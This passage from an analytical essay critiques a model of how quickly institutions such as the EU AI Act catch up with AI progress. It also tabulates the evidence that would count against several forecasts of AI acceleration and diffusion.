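The number 1.386 comes from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months. The technology is at 20 per cent on launch day, 50 per cent after a year and 94 per cent after three. For institutions, s is the time until coverage reaches about 10 per cent, and r, the rollout time, is how long coverage takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The midpoint, m, is halfway through the rollout. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while technology is ahead.

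Kim takes the values of s and r from the EU AI Act. The Act became law 1.67 years after ChatGPT's launch, so s = 1.67, and most of it was due to apply two years later, so r = 2.

| Strategy | s | r | Midpoint | Reduction in burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 years | 2 years | 2.67 years | None |
| Start a year earlier | 0.67 years | 2 years | 1.67 years | 64.2% |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 years | 1 year | 2.17 years | 30.3% |

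Kim concludes that starting early is about twice as effective as rolling out faster. But this follows almost entirely from how the midpoint is defined, as the start date plus half the rollout time (m = s + r/2). Starting a year earlier therefore brings the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by only six months. When both strategies bring the midpoint forward by six months, their effects are nearly equal, with an earlier start reducing the burden by about 33 per cent and a faster rollout by about 30 per cent.

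The model also can't show which strategy is easier. Kim describes an earlier start as beginning legislative discussions sooner, but measures it by the date the act became law. The EU already had a draft when ChatGPT came out, so to reduce s by a year, it would have had to finish the act sooner.

The model assumes that early rules have no drawbacks and work as well as later ones. It leaves out Collingridge's point that people know little at the start, and Rinehart's that a bad rule is hard to repeal. Kim suggests beginning with guidelines or other non-binding measures. These would probably be quicker to adopt, but they count as much as enforceable law in the coverage curve.

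Most importantly, the model assumes that AI won't outpace institutions for long. Both curves level off at 1, so institutions always catch up. If the technology's doubling time falls from six months to three and nothing else changes, the burden rises by only about 9 per cent, because the technology still reaches its midpoint after one year. A model of continuing acceleration would need a technology curve without a fixed ceiling.

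Kim acknowledges that the percentages illustrate the model's structure and aren't precise predictions. The formulas can still show how much the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk uses might matter. If the whole rollout took until the new date, December 2027, r would rise from 2 years to about 3.3, and the burden would be about 45 per cent above the baseline.

### What would count against each argument

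The arguments bear on different parts of the window, so evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

| Argument | What it bears on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed century (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Change during the response lag | AI does most research work for several years, but new drugs, materials and machines arrive no faster |
| Twofold acceleration (METR) | Change per month, not directly any of the three terms | Anthropic's progress returns to its earlier rate on new, harder tests |
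| Superhuman researcher in 2027 (AI Futures Project) | Mainly build-up time | Companies don't slow down, yet still depend on human researchers well after 2027 |
| AI as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Build-up time, where customers are organisations, and the time incumbents need to copy | Large organisations rebuild their work around AI within a year or two |
| Resilience (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Harm during the window, not its length | Well-prepared hospitals and power grids suffer as much as unprepared ones |
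| Reaction before arrival (Jedlička) | Response lag | The most feared uses of AI spread for years without organised opposition or new limits |
| Faster regulators | Response lag | Agencies that use AI take as long to enforce a limit as those that don't |
| Early start (Kim) | Response lag | Places that acted early have as much harm as those that acted late |

Diffusion delay is missing from the middle column because it is mostly a given in these arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan assume it will stay at a few months for the best models. A growing lag for open-weight models would count against that assumption, as would a decision by leading companies to stop selling their best models to the public.

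By early 2028 it should be clear whether AI companies still need human researchers, although one failed prediction can't refute a forecast that called the outcome only likely. The prediction that AI will outstrip regulators within ten years is harder to test because it doesn't specify which rules have to be late, or by how much.
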